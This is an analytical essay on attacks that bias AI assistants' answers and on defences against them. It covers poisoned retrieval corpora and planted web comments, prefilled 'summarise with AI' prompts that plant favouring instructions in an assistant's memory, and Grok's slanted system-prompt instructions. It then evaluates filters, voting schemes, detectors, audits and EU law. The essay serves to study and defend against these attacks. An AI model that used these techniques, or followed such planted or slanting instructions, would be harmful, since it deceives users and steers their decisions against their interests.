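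The agents' high correction rate and high false-positive rate might have the same cause. Asking about manipulation suggests that there may have been some, and presenting new evidence after a decision suggests that the decision was wrong. An agent that follows these cues would score high on both rates without judging the evidence. Researchers could test this by giving irrelevant new evidence to agents that had already chosen correctly and counting how many switched.

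Only 40% of people corrected themselves, which isn't unusually low. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, people's beliefs stayed the same in 59.0% of cases after they read an AI system's analysis. They became more confident in their answer in 35.9% of cases and less confident in 5.1%.

Some people's preferences may also have weakened without changing their choice. Valerio Capraro, a psychologist and co-author of the film-question experiments, said in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own and move partway towards it. Someone who strongly prefers B after a slanted answer could come to prefer it half as strongly and still buy it. She would count as uncorrected even though the evidence had influenced her.

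People do change their minds readily in some settings. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data, who analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent. The agent's lean made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a side they had already taken. So the 40% may reflect how the new evidence reached people as much as their stubbornness. Asif and colleagues also report that people recovered most slowly from manipulation that appealed to authority, though the problems with that study's measures make this weak evidence.

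### Which manipulation did the damage?

The headline figures in *The Illusion of Choice* don't show how much the poisoned sources and the reframing instructions each contributed. This matters for preventing the harm, because cleaning the corpus would not fix a slanted system prompt.

An agent's instructions can strongly influence people's decisions without any false documents. In Sabour and colleagues' study, agents with hidden objectives moved many people to harmful options, though some of the products on offer didn't exist. The study by Herdagdelen and colleagues is a cleaner test because the agent had to make the best honest case for its side. Each specialist made four analytical decisions and a final policy recommendation. For each of these, a coin flip the specialists didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

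They followed the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation raised support for the option it favored by only 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But its leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the final recommendation mostly through the earlier decisions.

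More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the specialists had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Since both options were defensible, the study can't show that anyone decided badly. *The Illusion of Choice* had a known best option and could measure the harm, but it didn't separate the causes. A better experiment would measure the harm and separate the causes.

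### An experiment that would separate the causes

The standard tool is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors. Here the factors would be the sources (clean or poisoned) and the system prompt (neutral or reframing). The accuracy figures in the table are invented.

| | Neutral prompt | Reframing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sources | 80% | 65% |
| Poisoned sources | 60% | 30% |

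In this example, the combined manipulation lowers the result by 50 points, from 80% to 30%. Poisoned sources alone lower it by 20 points and the reframing prompt alone lowers it by 15, for a total of 35. The remaining 15 points are the interaction, the extra harm that appears only when both are present. Comparing only the 80% with the 30% would not separate these effects.

As the generator buyer's case showed, this kind of interaction wouldn't prove that one manipulation made the other more persuasive. The researchers should therefore also record how strongly each person prefers the chosen option.

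People and agents would both be tested in all four combinations, with the same documents and tasks. Half of the agents would search the documents themselves, and the other half would read the assistant's answer, as the people would. To keep everything else the same, the study could follow Usman's protocol, which varies only what an agent reads.

The simplest way to compare people and agents is to show them all the same stored answers, but that removes the conversation, which can change the advice a model gives. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a language model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials when asked directly. When it advised people in conversation, it adapted to their point of view and came to resemble human advisors. The study also shows that, without manipulation, an agent's choice can differ greatly from a person's, so each group needs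 its own neutral baseline.

After the first decision, a second coin flip would determine whether the new evidence was sound or misleading, even for those who had chosen correctly. This would test the argument about readiness to revise. Everyone would also answer the same question about manipulation, once before disclosure and once after, to give comparable hit rates and false-positive rates for both groups.

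The interaction takes the most people to measure, because its estimate combines the errors of all four cells. If each person makes one decision and accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√n, with n people in each cell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 350 people per cell, or 1,400 in total. A comparison of two groups could detect a 15-point difference with about 350 people in total.

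One invented task also can't show how the results carry over to real decisions, where people have money at stake and some knowledge of their own. Repeating the experiment in three fields would take about 4,200 people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited more than twice as many, 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, to test one AI model's influence in public policy, finance and health.

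## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

People have tried to bias real assistants through public web pages, the memory an assistant keeps about its user, and system prompts. In several of these cases, journalists and researchers found that the assistant's answers had changed. It is much harder to tell whether anyone's decisions changed, because outside an experiment nobody knows what a person would have chosen if the assistant had been an unbiased one.

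### A champion with no rivals

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs, citing results from a South Dakota contest he had made up. According to his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, ChatGPT and Google then named him the champion whenever anyone asked. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that his site gets little traffic and that he ran the test after a tip that people were doing this all over the internet. His test used the live web, whereas the WARP researchers had kept their fake recommendations off it.

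The answers changed, but nobody had to make a decision based on them. The subject also made the attack easy, because there were probably no accurate pages about hot-dog-eating journalists to fill the top-k instead, and the models are unlikely to have learned anything about these journalists in training. A false claim about generator A would have to compete with manuals and test reports.

The marketing agency Fractl ran a test closer to shopping. Models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, ConsumerAffairs reported. That is the highest figure, not the typical one, and Fractl sells online visibility, so it benefits if companies worry about what assistants recommend.

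On 15 May 2026, Google clarified its spam policy to count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. The earlier wording, which Search Engine Land printed beside the new one, mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. According to PPC Land (2026), the change applied existing rules and added none. The policy covers Google's own search products, so it doesn't stop anyone from writing pages to manipulate other assistants. It also doesn't include the number of sites Google has caught.

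### Did someone plant the propaganda, or was there nothing better to find?

The think tank Demos studied a Russian influence operation called the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. For *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting content into AI answers.

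Of 3,000 responses, 16.6% served the operation's aims by endorsing its claims, repeating them uncritically or treating them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes one case in which GPT-4.1 Mini cited the operation as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to its troops.

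OpenAI replied that it had retired that model, which had been available only to developers. Mistral also said that the raw model in the test was different from its finished product. The results are therefore a better guide to the models developers might build on than to how public chatbots would have answered.

Demos argues that the operation designed its pages for machines. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 98% of the audited pages had a setting that lets AI crawlers extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, responds that a standard plugin for the website software WordPress applies this setting automatically, and that Demos's own release page has it too. If so, the setting is weak evidence of intent, because innocent sites also have it.

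Another objection in the blog is that Demos never checked whether the models had memorised the stories during training. The responses cited the operation's material through 437 different links, so retrieval is the more likely explanation for many of them, though a model can also reproduce a link it has memorised.

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, accused it of "LLM grooming", or flooding the internet with propaganda so that chatbots will repeat it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by putting 13 questions to four chatbots and collecting 416 answers. A rival explanation for why chatbots repeat propaganda is the data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published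 little.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers (8%) and used it to support a falsehood in only four of those. Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that matched stories the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, so they attributed the citations to data voids instead.

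That argument is stronger against poisoned training data than against planted documents. A retrieval system returns a planted document only when a question resembles it, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, so retrieval poisoning would also produce a narrow pattern.

The two explanations are also compatible, since someone could seed a false page and the retriever could then pick it because of a data void. Anyone who wants a false page retrieved has reason to choose a subject that no reliable pages cover, and earlier research cited in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) suggests that hostile states may be doing so. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that people can create data voids artificially.

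The Cipher Brief describes leaked documents that set out a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. The documents provide some direct evidence of intent, but they don't show whether the plan worked.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search, which the other tests did not do. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and to search engines. The chatbots left a falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

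| Test | Chatbots or models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13, some broad and some very narrow | 5% supported the false claim |
| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | Based on 50 claims, in three languages | 16.6% served the operation's aims |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 30, half of them assuming the falsehood was true | About 25% failed to debunk it clearly |

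The rising percentages don't show a trend, because they were measured differently. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the false claim. An earlier NewsGuard report on the Pravda network put the rate at 33%, but Alyukov and colleagues object that it counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

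In NPR's results, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed than in those where it succeeded, which resembles the effect of a poisoned document. Those sources may have caused the failures, or there may have been few good sources on those topics. None of the tests measured whether readers believed the answers or acted on them.

### Shops that shouldn't have been recommended

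In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers included at least one risky site, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. About 9% of all 6,795 answers included a risky site, so roughly 5% of the total recommended one.

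Of the 718 web addresses Podqi flagged as risky, 367 were inactive, according to ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini*. A dead link wastes a shopper's time but doesn't take her money. The percentages count answers, not addresses, so they don't show how often an assistant sent someone to a working scam.

The test doesn't prove that anyone planted the sites for assistants to find. Criminals built fake shops to fool people long before chatbots existed, and a retriever may pick those too. The models probably made some of the errors themselves. Origo's *Veszélyes webáruházakat ajánlhat a ChatGPT, a Gemini és a Perplexity* (2026) reports that assistants sometimes listed regional shops that didn't exist. Questions about a brand's shops in different countries produced risky sites in 16% of answers, and the problem was about twice as common for small brands as for large ones. Both patterns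 are consistent with a shortage of good pages.

Another case comes closer to showing that people's decisions changed. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* describes copies of British retailers' websites that take payment for goods that never arrive. AI recommendations were sending these sites hundreds of visitors a day, according to data from the scam-checking service Ask Silver. The answers therefore influenced where people went, but nobody has published how many paid. Tom's Guide has one first-hand account, from a reporter who bought from a fake shop found through ChatGPT.

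National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, suggests that criminals poisoned the models' training data, but the research it cites shows only that such poisoning is possible. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by removing the sites from ChatGPT's search index. This would not remove anything a model had learned in training, which suggests that the sites reached ChatGPT through search instead.

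One of the copied retailers, Russell & Bromley, had gone into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, and Russell & Bromley no longer has its own website, so a shopper looking for one would find no genuine site to compare with the copies.

### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add instructions that favoured them to this memory. They usually used a button labelled as a way to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future.

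Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies over 60 days while reviewing links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools and website plugins make such buttons easy to add.

Suppose the generator buyer clicks one of these buttons on a dealer's blog in March. In June she asks her assistant which generator to buy. The retriever returns three genuine test reports, but the assistant now treats the dealer as an authority and favours the machine he sells. An investigator who asked the same question from another account would see an ordinary answer.

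| | Poisoned corpus | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Anyone whose question retrieves the document | The person who clicked |
| When it acts | When the document reaches the top-k | In later conversations that draw on the memory |
| How the model treats it | As evidence about the world | As the user's own wish |
| Who can remove it | Whoever controls the corpus | The user, if she thinks to look |

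The attack in the third row matters most for a model that ranks instructions by authority, because the planted request appears to come from the user. This makes the attack closer to prompt injection than to misleading evidence.

Microsoft documented attempts but gave no success rate. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical, so the report contains no evidence of a changed decision.

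### What Grok was told to ignore

The best-documented case of a slanted system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. According to posts quoted by the Latin Times, the instruction was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. This was reframing by selection, in the terms used earlier, because the prompt instructed Grok to leave out critical articles that were still on the web.

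An instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk did change Grok 3's answers, though the independent evidence is thin. Users who asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of misinformation saw in its displayed reasoning that it had been given this instruction. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once, but Grok was naming Trump again by the time the article was published.

xAI confirmed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. No outsider seems to have verified who made the change or why. But if Babuschkin's account is accurate, one employee could alter what Grok told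 its users about its owner without anyone reviewing the edit.

In July 2025, xAI made a second change, telling Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Users complained that its answers had moved to the right. One answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). An expert blamed the new instruction. That is plausible, but complaints and single answers can't show how much the instruction shifted Grok's answers overall.

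Reading a system prompt doesn't always reveal which sources a model will favor. Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, although The Decoder notes that its system prompt didn't tell it to. The prompt asked for sources representing all sides. The programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model "knew" that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI.

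Advertising gives operators a commercial reason to slant answers. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Users can check the first two promises on the screen, but the third depends on instructions and training that they can't see. Judging by the bookshop experiment, the third promise matters most, because the model's wording swayed shoppers far more than the placement of sponsored books did.

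### Why nobody knows how common it is

The Grok instruction became known because users could read it. Users normally can't see a dealer's system prompt or the memory of anyone else's assistant. Microsoft could count only the attempts in emailed links, so its count leaves out anyone who clicked a button on a website. It also didn't say how many people clicked, so we can't calculate a rate from its 50 attempts.

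A single odd recommendation is weak evidence of manipulation, because chatbots' answers also vary without it. In Fractl's test, about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question again. Alyukov and colleagues compared each chatbot's answers to the same question and found that Gemini's differed on whether they supported a false claim in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

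A single normal answer also proves little. If a manipulation changes one answer in twenty, someone who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it and would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. By then the company might have fixed it. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. This is good for users, but later researchers can't repeat the test.

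The choice of questions affects the rate too. Podqi found risky sites in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops. With an invented rate of 6% for all other questions, 11% of answers would contain a risky site if half of real shoppers' questions were about regional shops, and 6.5% would if one in twenty were. Google objected to NPR's test because it considered the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Google may be right, but outsiders can't check without knowing what people ask.

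The companies that run the assistants could tell from their logs which documents an assistant retrieved and how often people asked about a subject. Alyukov and colleagues want these companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots and to give auditors better access. Logs would be less useful for establishing intent, since a planted review can look just like an honest one. They also don't cover what the user does after reading the answer. If the generator buyer reads a slanted comparison and orders B from a dealer, the assistant's log contains the comparison and the dealer's accounts contain the sale, but no record shows that she would otherwise have bought A.

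## Which defences work against which manipulation?

It is hard to prove after a purchase that a manipulated answer caused it, so it makes more sense to stop the manipulation before the buyer reads the answer. But most defences work against only one kind of manipulation. A filter that catches a forged test report on generator A may let through ten accurate articles about how quiet C is. And no document filter will stop a dealer from telling his own assistant to favour B.

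### False documents in the corpus

An operator can keep false documents out of the corpus by controlling who writes to it. If only two employees can edit the dealer's test reports and the system records every change, an outsider can't add or alter a report, and the dealer can trace a forged one to whoever added it. An assistant that searches the web can't control who writes there, but it can choose which sites to read.

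Zhang and colleagues, who devised the WARP attack, blocked eight sites with user-written content and reran all 176 questions on Co-STORM. A planted comment can't influence an agent that never reads the page, so they measured the block's side effects. The agent read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search for replacements. A language model's ratings of the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, although the researchers write in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports.

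Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes, so they may miss what the reports lost. Someone buying a generator might want to know how well generator A starts after three winters in a shed, and owners on a forum are more likely to tell her than the manufacturer. A block list also misses hacked sites and any open forum that isn't on it.

Forum moderators can also defend against such attacks. After a draft of the WARP paper became public, moderators of Reddit groups about supplements said people were already attempting them, and changed how they moderate.

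Adding clean documents helps a little. In the 432 configurations that Pereira and colleagues tested, adding a second, clean copy of the collection lowered the attack success rate by about 4 percentage points. Poisoning the second copy as well raised it by about 6, which more than cancelled the gain. The choice of retriever mattered more. Compared with keyword search, a retriever based on embeddings lowered the attack success rate by about 7 points, and one that follows links between related documents lowered it by about 14. But the planted texts opened with the question and repeated its key terms, which makes them easy to find by keyword search, so the difference might be smaller with another attack.

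### Spotting a false document after retrieval

Some early attacks produced garbled text, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity, or how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing their planted text with 300 ordinary ones. The planted text made the snippets more fluent, so a filter that discards awkward writing would have removed genuine comments first. A filter that discarded fluent writing instead would have identified the poisoned snippet in a random pair at most 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also lists perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and checks on retrieval consistency among the defences that remain ineffective.

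A language model could screen each snippet instead. Screening only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues give these figures but don't report how many planted comments the screening would catch.

They also checked the finished reports for signs of manipulation. The poisoned reports resembled clean reports on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions within the same topic resembled each other. Reports on different questions are likely to differ anyway, so comparing two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer test. Even if that test revealed a difference, a user would have no clean report to compare with hers.

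**Reading the model's internal activity.** *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. It records them at the last piece of the input, just before the model starts to answer. It then uses a small neural network trained to place similar activation patterns close together. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label, "correct" or "poisoned".

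The detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It took about two milliseconds per answer and worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. The five models, which ranged from GPT2-XL to Llama 2 13B, were small and are now old.

RevPRAG may have succeeded partly because the planted texts were easy to recognise. On the same data, with Llama 3 8B, a classifier that judged the retrieved documents without looking inside the model caught 94.6% to 97.7% of the poisoned cases, with false-positive rates of 1.8% to 7.0%. RevPRAG's training examples also included only correct answers from accurate documents and wrong answers from poisoned ones, so the results don't show how it would label a mistake that poisoning didn't cause or an answer slanted by accurate documents.

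The detector catches 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, so if one answer in a hundred were poisoned, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have, and it flags bad answers without supplying better ones.

**Combining several signals.** Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an evaluation agent that gives each answer a score called the Trust Index:

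T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the retrieved documents support the answer, and C how well the documents agree with each other. P is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on signs such as phrases meant to override instructions, contradictions within a document, and an embedding far from those of the other documents. The agent flags the answer if T falls below 0.5. The last term can lower T by at most 0.25, so if P exceeds 0.7, the agent also multiplies T by a factor that can cut it by up to 40%.

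Suppose a forger changes one number in a genuine test report, so that generator A appears to have stopped nine times instead of once, and the assistant repeats the false number. F might be 0.9, because the assistant repeated the forged report faithfully. C might also be 0.9 if the other documents don't mention the test. Both values are invented. In the experiments, P stayed near 0.32 for edits of this kind. The score is then 0.36 + 0.315 + 0.17, or about 0.85, and the agent trusts the answer.

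The main results follow the same pattern. Each test had 100 samples, 15 of them poisoned.

| What the attacker did to the document | Poisoned samples caught, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Added a command | 15 |
| Added a contradicting statement | 8 |
| Added false qualifiers or hedges | 3 |
| Swapped names or numbers in place | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 6 |

The agent was best at catching commands, which are prompt injection rather than misleading evidence. Its accuracy on the mixture was 91%, but an agent that trusted everything would have scored 85%. It raised no false alarms there, so someone who saw an alarm could take it seriously. Giri and colleagues point out that they counted a poisoned document as missed even if the retriever never picked it, so the agent may have caught a larger share of those it saw.

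The agent did worse elsewhere. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, its accuracy was 73%, below the 85% for trusting everything. It scored 71% when Qwen 3.5 35B wrote the answers, because that model's hedged style lowered F even when the answers were right. Adjusting the threshold for each model helped. In a test on 40 rules for writing secure software, the agent caught 58% of swapped facts, but about 71% of its alarms were false. It also added almost 15 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

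### Answering separately and voting

When a model reads all its retrieved passages together, one of them can override the rest. RobustRAG, the system Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then using software to combine the answers.

Free-form answers are hard to count as votes, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" agree but don't match. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each passage separately, so no passage can add more than 1 to a word's total, however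 persuasive it is.

Suppose the buyer's assistant retrieves ten documents, four of them planted. If the six honest ones all give the right answer, the right answer wins 6 to 4. But if three of those six don't address the question, the false answer wins 4 to 3. The second case is plausible, since the CorruptRAG paper found that few of the top passages usually support the right answer.

Voting fails when planted documents fill most of the top-k results, as they did in PoisonedRAG's main test. Xiang and colleagues say that useful honest passages have to outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

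When the attacker controls only one passage in ten, RobustRAG can guarantee correct answers to some questions whatever that passage says, which filters cannot do. This guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of those with short free-form answers. Other questions may also be answered correctly under a real attack, but there is no proof that they will be. With Mistral 7B and questions from RealtimeQA, one PoisonedRAG passage cut accuracy to 16% without the defence. With RobustRAG's keyword voting, accuracy was 72% and the attack succeeded 15% of the time. The share of questions with a guarantee falls as the number of planted passages grows, and it reaches zero at five in ten.

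Ordinary accuracy on short questions fell by at most 7 percentage points, but scores for written biographies fell by as much as 15 points out of 100. Reading passages separately also makes comparison harder. If one document contains A's endurance test and another contains B's, no single reading shows which machine stopped less often. Reading passages in small groups helps, but then one planted passage can spoil a whole group.

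Voting treats every document equally, though some are more trustworthy than others. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses the search engine's ranking or another sign of reliability to select documents and combine answers, and it has provable guarantees under certain assumptions. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Rankings based only on similarity to the question are a poor guide to reliability, since PoisonedRAG makes its documents similar to the question. A web search engine's rankings are probably harder to fake, but WARP avoids having to fake them by adding a comment to a page that already ranks well.

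Attackers who know how a filter works usually do better against it, so tests with fixed attacks tend to flatter a defence.

### True documents that all lean one way

Voting does not help if every planted passage is accurate. If all five retrieved articles emphasise quietness, the answers generated separately from each will too, and the vote will be unanimous. Fact-checking also fails, as Wu and Saxena found with WikiCheck.

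An assistant could deliberately pick passages that differ from each other. Wu and Saxena tested two methods that do this, MMR and SMART. With five planted passages per question, the methods cut the planted share of what the model read from over 90% to between 21% and 23%. But even with no attack, they also cut the share of relevant passages among the five passages the model read, from 64% to about 35%.

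Their own filter, BiasDef, looks for a group of passages that are both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided. It works as follows:

1. The retriever collects more candidates than the model will read, 20 for a final five in the experiments.
2. BiasDef works out a polarization axis from the candidates themselves and gives each one a polarization score.
3. It ranks the candidates by similarity to the question and tries drawing a line at different places in the ranking. For each line, it measures how much the viewpoints above differ from those below, and it keeps the line where the difference peaks.
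4. It clears passages above the line whose viewpoints resemble those below it.
5. It adds passages below the line whose embeddings lie close to the suspicious group.
6. It removes the suspicious passages and gives the model the most relevant of the rest.

The measure in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σᵢ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

BiasDef divides the range of polarization scores into bands. P(i) is the share of passages above the line that fall in band i, and Q(i) is the same share for passages below the line. Comparing P and Q gives zero when the two groups have the same mix of viewpoints.

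Suppose the buyer's question retrieves 20 candidates. The ten most relevant are planted, and all favour quietness. Of the ten honest ones, three favour quietness and seven favour something else. The table uses only these two bands, and the numbers are invented.

| Position of the line | Favour quietness, above | Favour quietness, below | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 passages, all planted | 100% | 53% | 0.63 |
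| After 10 passages, all planted | 100% | 30% | 1.20 |
| After 15 passages, 10 of them planted | 80% | 20% | 0.83 |

The divergence peaks where the planted passages end, so BiasDef would remove exactly those ten. Wu and Saxena prove that this peak occurs whenever all the planted passages are more relevant and more extreme than the honest ones. In practice, planted and honest passages often overlap on these measures, so the filter needs the two corrections that follow.

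With five planted passages, BiasDef cut the shift in GPT-4.1's answers from 115% to 12% of their original distance from zero for attacks in the negative direction, and from 185% to 19% for attacks in the positive direction. The filter added less than half a second per question.

The paper's headline result is that BiasDef reduced answer bias 6.2-fold compared with SMART, the best rival filter. The reduction compared with no defence was 8.8-fold. Both figures seem to be averages of six separate ratios, one for each combination of direction and number of planted passages. With one positive passage, BiasDef's shift was so small that SMART's was about 20 times as large, which pulls up the average. Dividing SMART's average shift by BiasDef's gives a reduction of about 3.8-fold, and the same calculation against no defence gives about 6.3-fold. The improvement is still large, but it varied more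 across the six combinations than the headline figure suggests.

BiasDef's failures also seem to be concentrated in a minority of questions. It removed every planted passage for more than 70% of questions, but when five were planted, they still made up 19% of the passages given to the model on average. If the 70% figure applies to that test, planted passages made up more than 60% on average for the remaining questions, so a buyer who asked one of those would get little protection.

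Planted passages that were less relevant or less extreme evaded the filter more often, though these are also less useful to an attacker. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of relevant passages from 64% to 56%. Like the polarization score, it is limited to a single axis, and it can't tell a planted cluster from a genuine consensus. If the best articles all correctly said that generator A was the most reliable, they could look just like an attack. Wu and Saxena found no sign that BiasDef made ordinary answers more neutral overall, but this doesn't rule out errors on particular questions.

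### When the operator is the manipulator

All these filters work only if the operator wants honest answers. A dealer who writes a slanted system prompt also chooses the retriever, the corpus and the filters, and he can switch off any filter he likes. Even if he left them all on, they would clean only the documents, and the model would still follow his instructions to slant the evidence.

Protection therefore has to come from someone he doesn't control. That could be the developer of the underlying model, whose rules override his. But in the bookshop experiment, models from five developers followed the instruction to persuade, so the developers' rules evidently allowed it. Labels don't help much either, as most people in that experiment still chose a sponsored book when it was labelled.

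**Published system prompts** would let anyone see an instruction to lead with running costs. The Grok episode shows that this can work, because xAI removed the instruction about Musk and Trump after users found it. But outsiders need a way to confirm that the published prompt is still in use. Publishing the prompt also doesn't reveal how the retriever ranks its results or what habits the model learned in training, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

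**Outside audits** can measure what an assistant does without relying on its operator's claims. An auditor could ask volunteers to shop with the assistant and compare their choices with those of volunteers using a neutral version. The auditor would need about 33 volunteers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as open persuasion had in the bookshop, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the effect of concealed persuasion would require about 180 per version.

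This assumes that the auditor knows which products to watch and can get a neutral version of the assistant, which only the operator can supply. If the auditor compared the assistant with another company's instead, they couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from differences between the models and documents. The operator could also behave well only during audits, so audits should be unannounced and look like ordinary use.

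**Access to raw sources** works best against false statements. If the prompt tells the assistant to give A a reliability score of 4, the buyer can open the test report and see that the score is 9. To detect selection, she needs every passage the retriever found, including those the answer doesn't cite. Even then, a slanted interpretation may mislead her, as it did the investors in Barron and Fries's experiment. A delegated agent can read the full set more easily than she can. But raw sources don't protect either of them from a forged report, because the forgery is itself one of the sources.

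**A second assistant** run by someone else has a different system prompt, so it may mention the endurance test that the dealer's assistant left out. If the two disagree, the buyer knows to look further, but not which one is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have retrieved the same poisoned page or run on the same model. A rival dealer's assistant may also have its own slant.

### What EU law forbids

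Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. It applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

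The dealer's prompt might meet all the conditions except the last. A buyer who ends up with B instead of A has a somewhat worse generator, which is probably not significant harm. The case would be stronger if the generator powered medical equipment at home, or if the assistant gave investment advice that cost someone her savings. Under the Act's preamble, serious financial harm can count, but ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The rule covers effects as well as aims, so a regulator might not have to prove what the dealer intended, but it would still have to show that the buyer would otherwise have chosen A.

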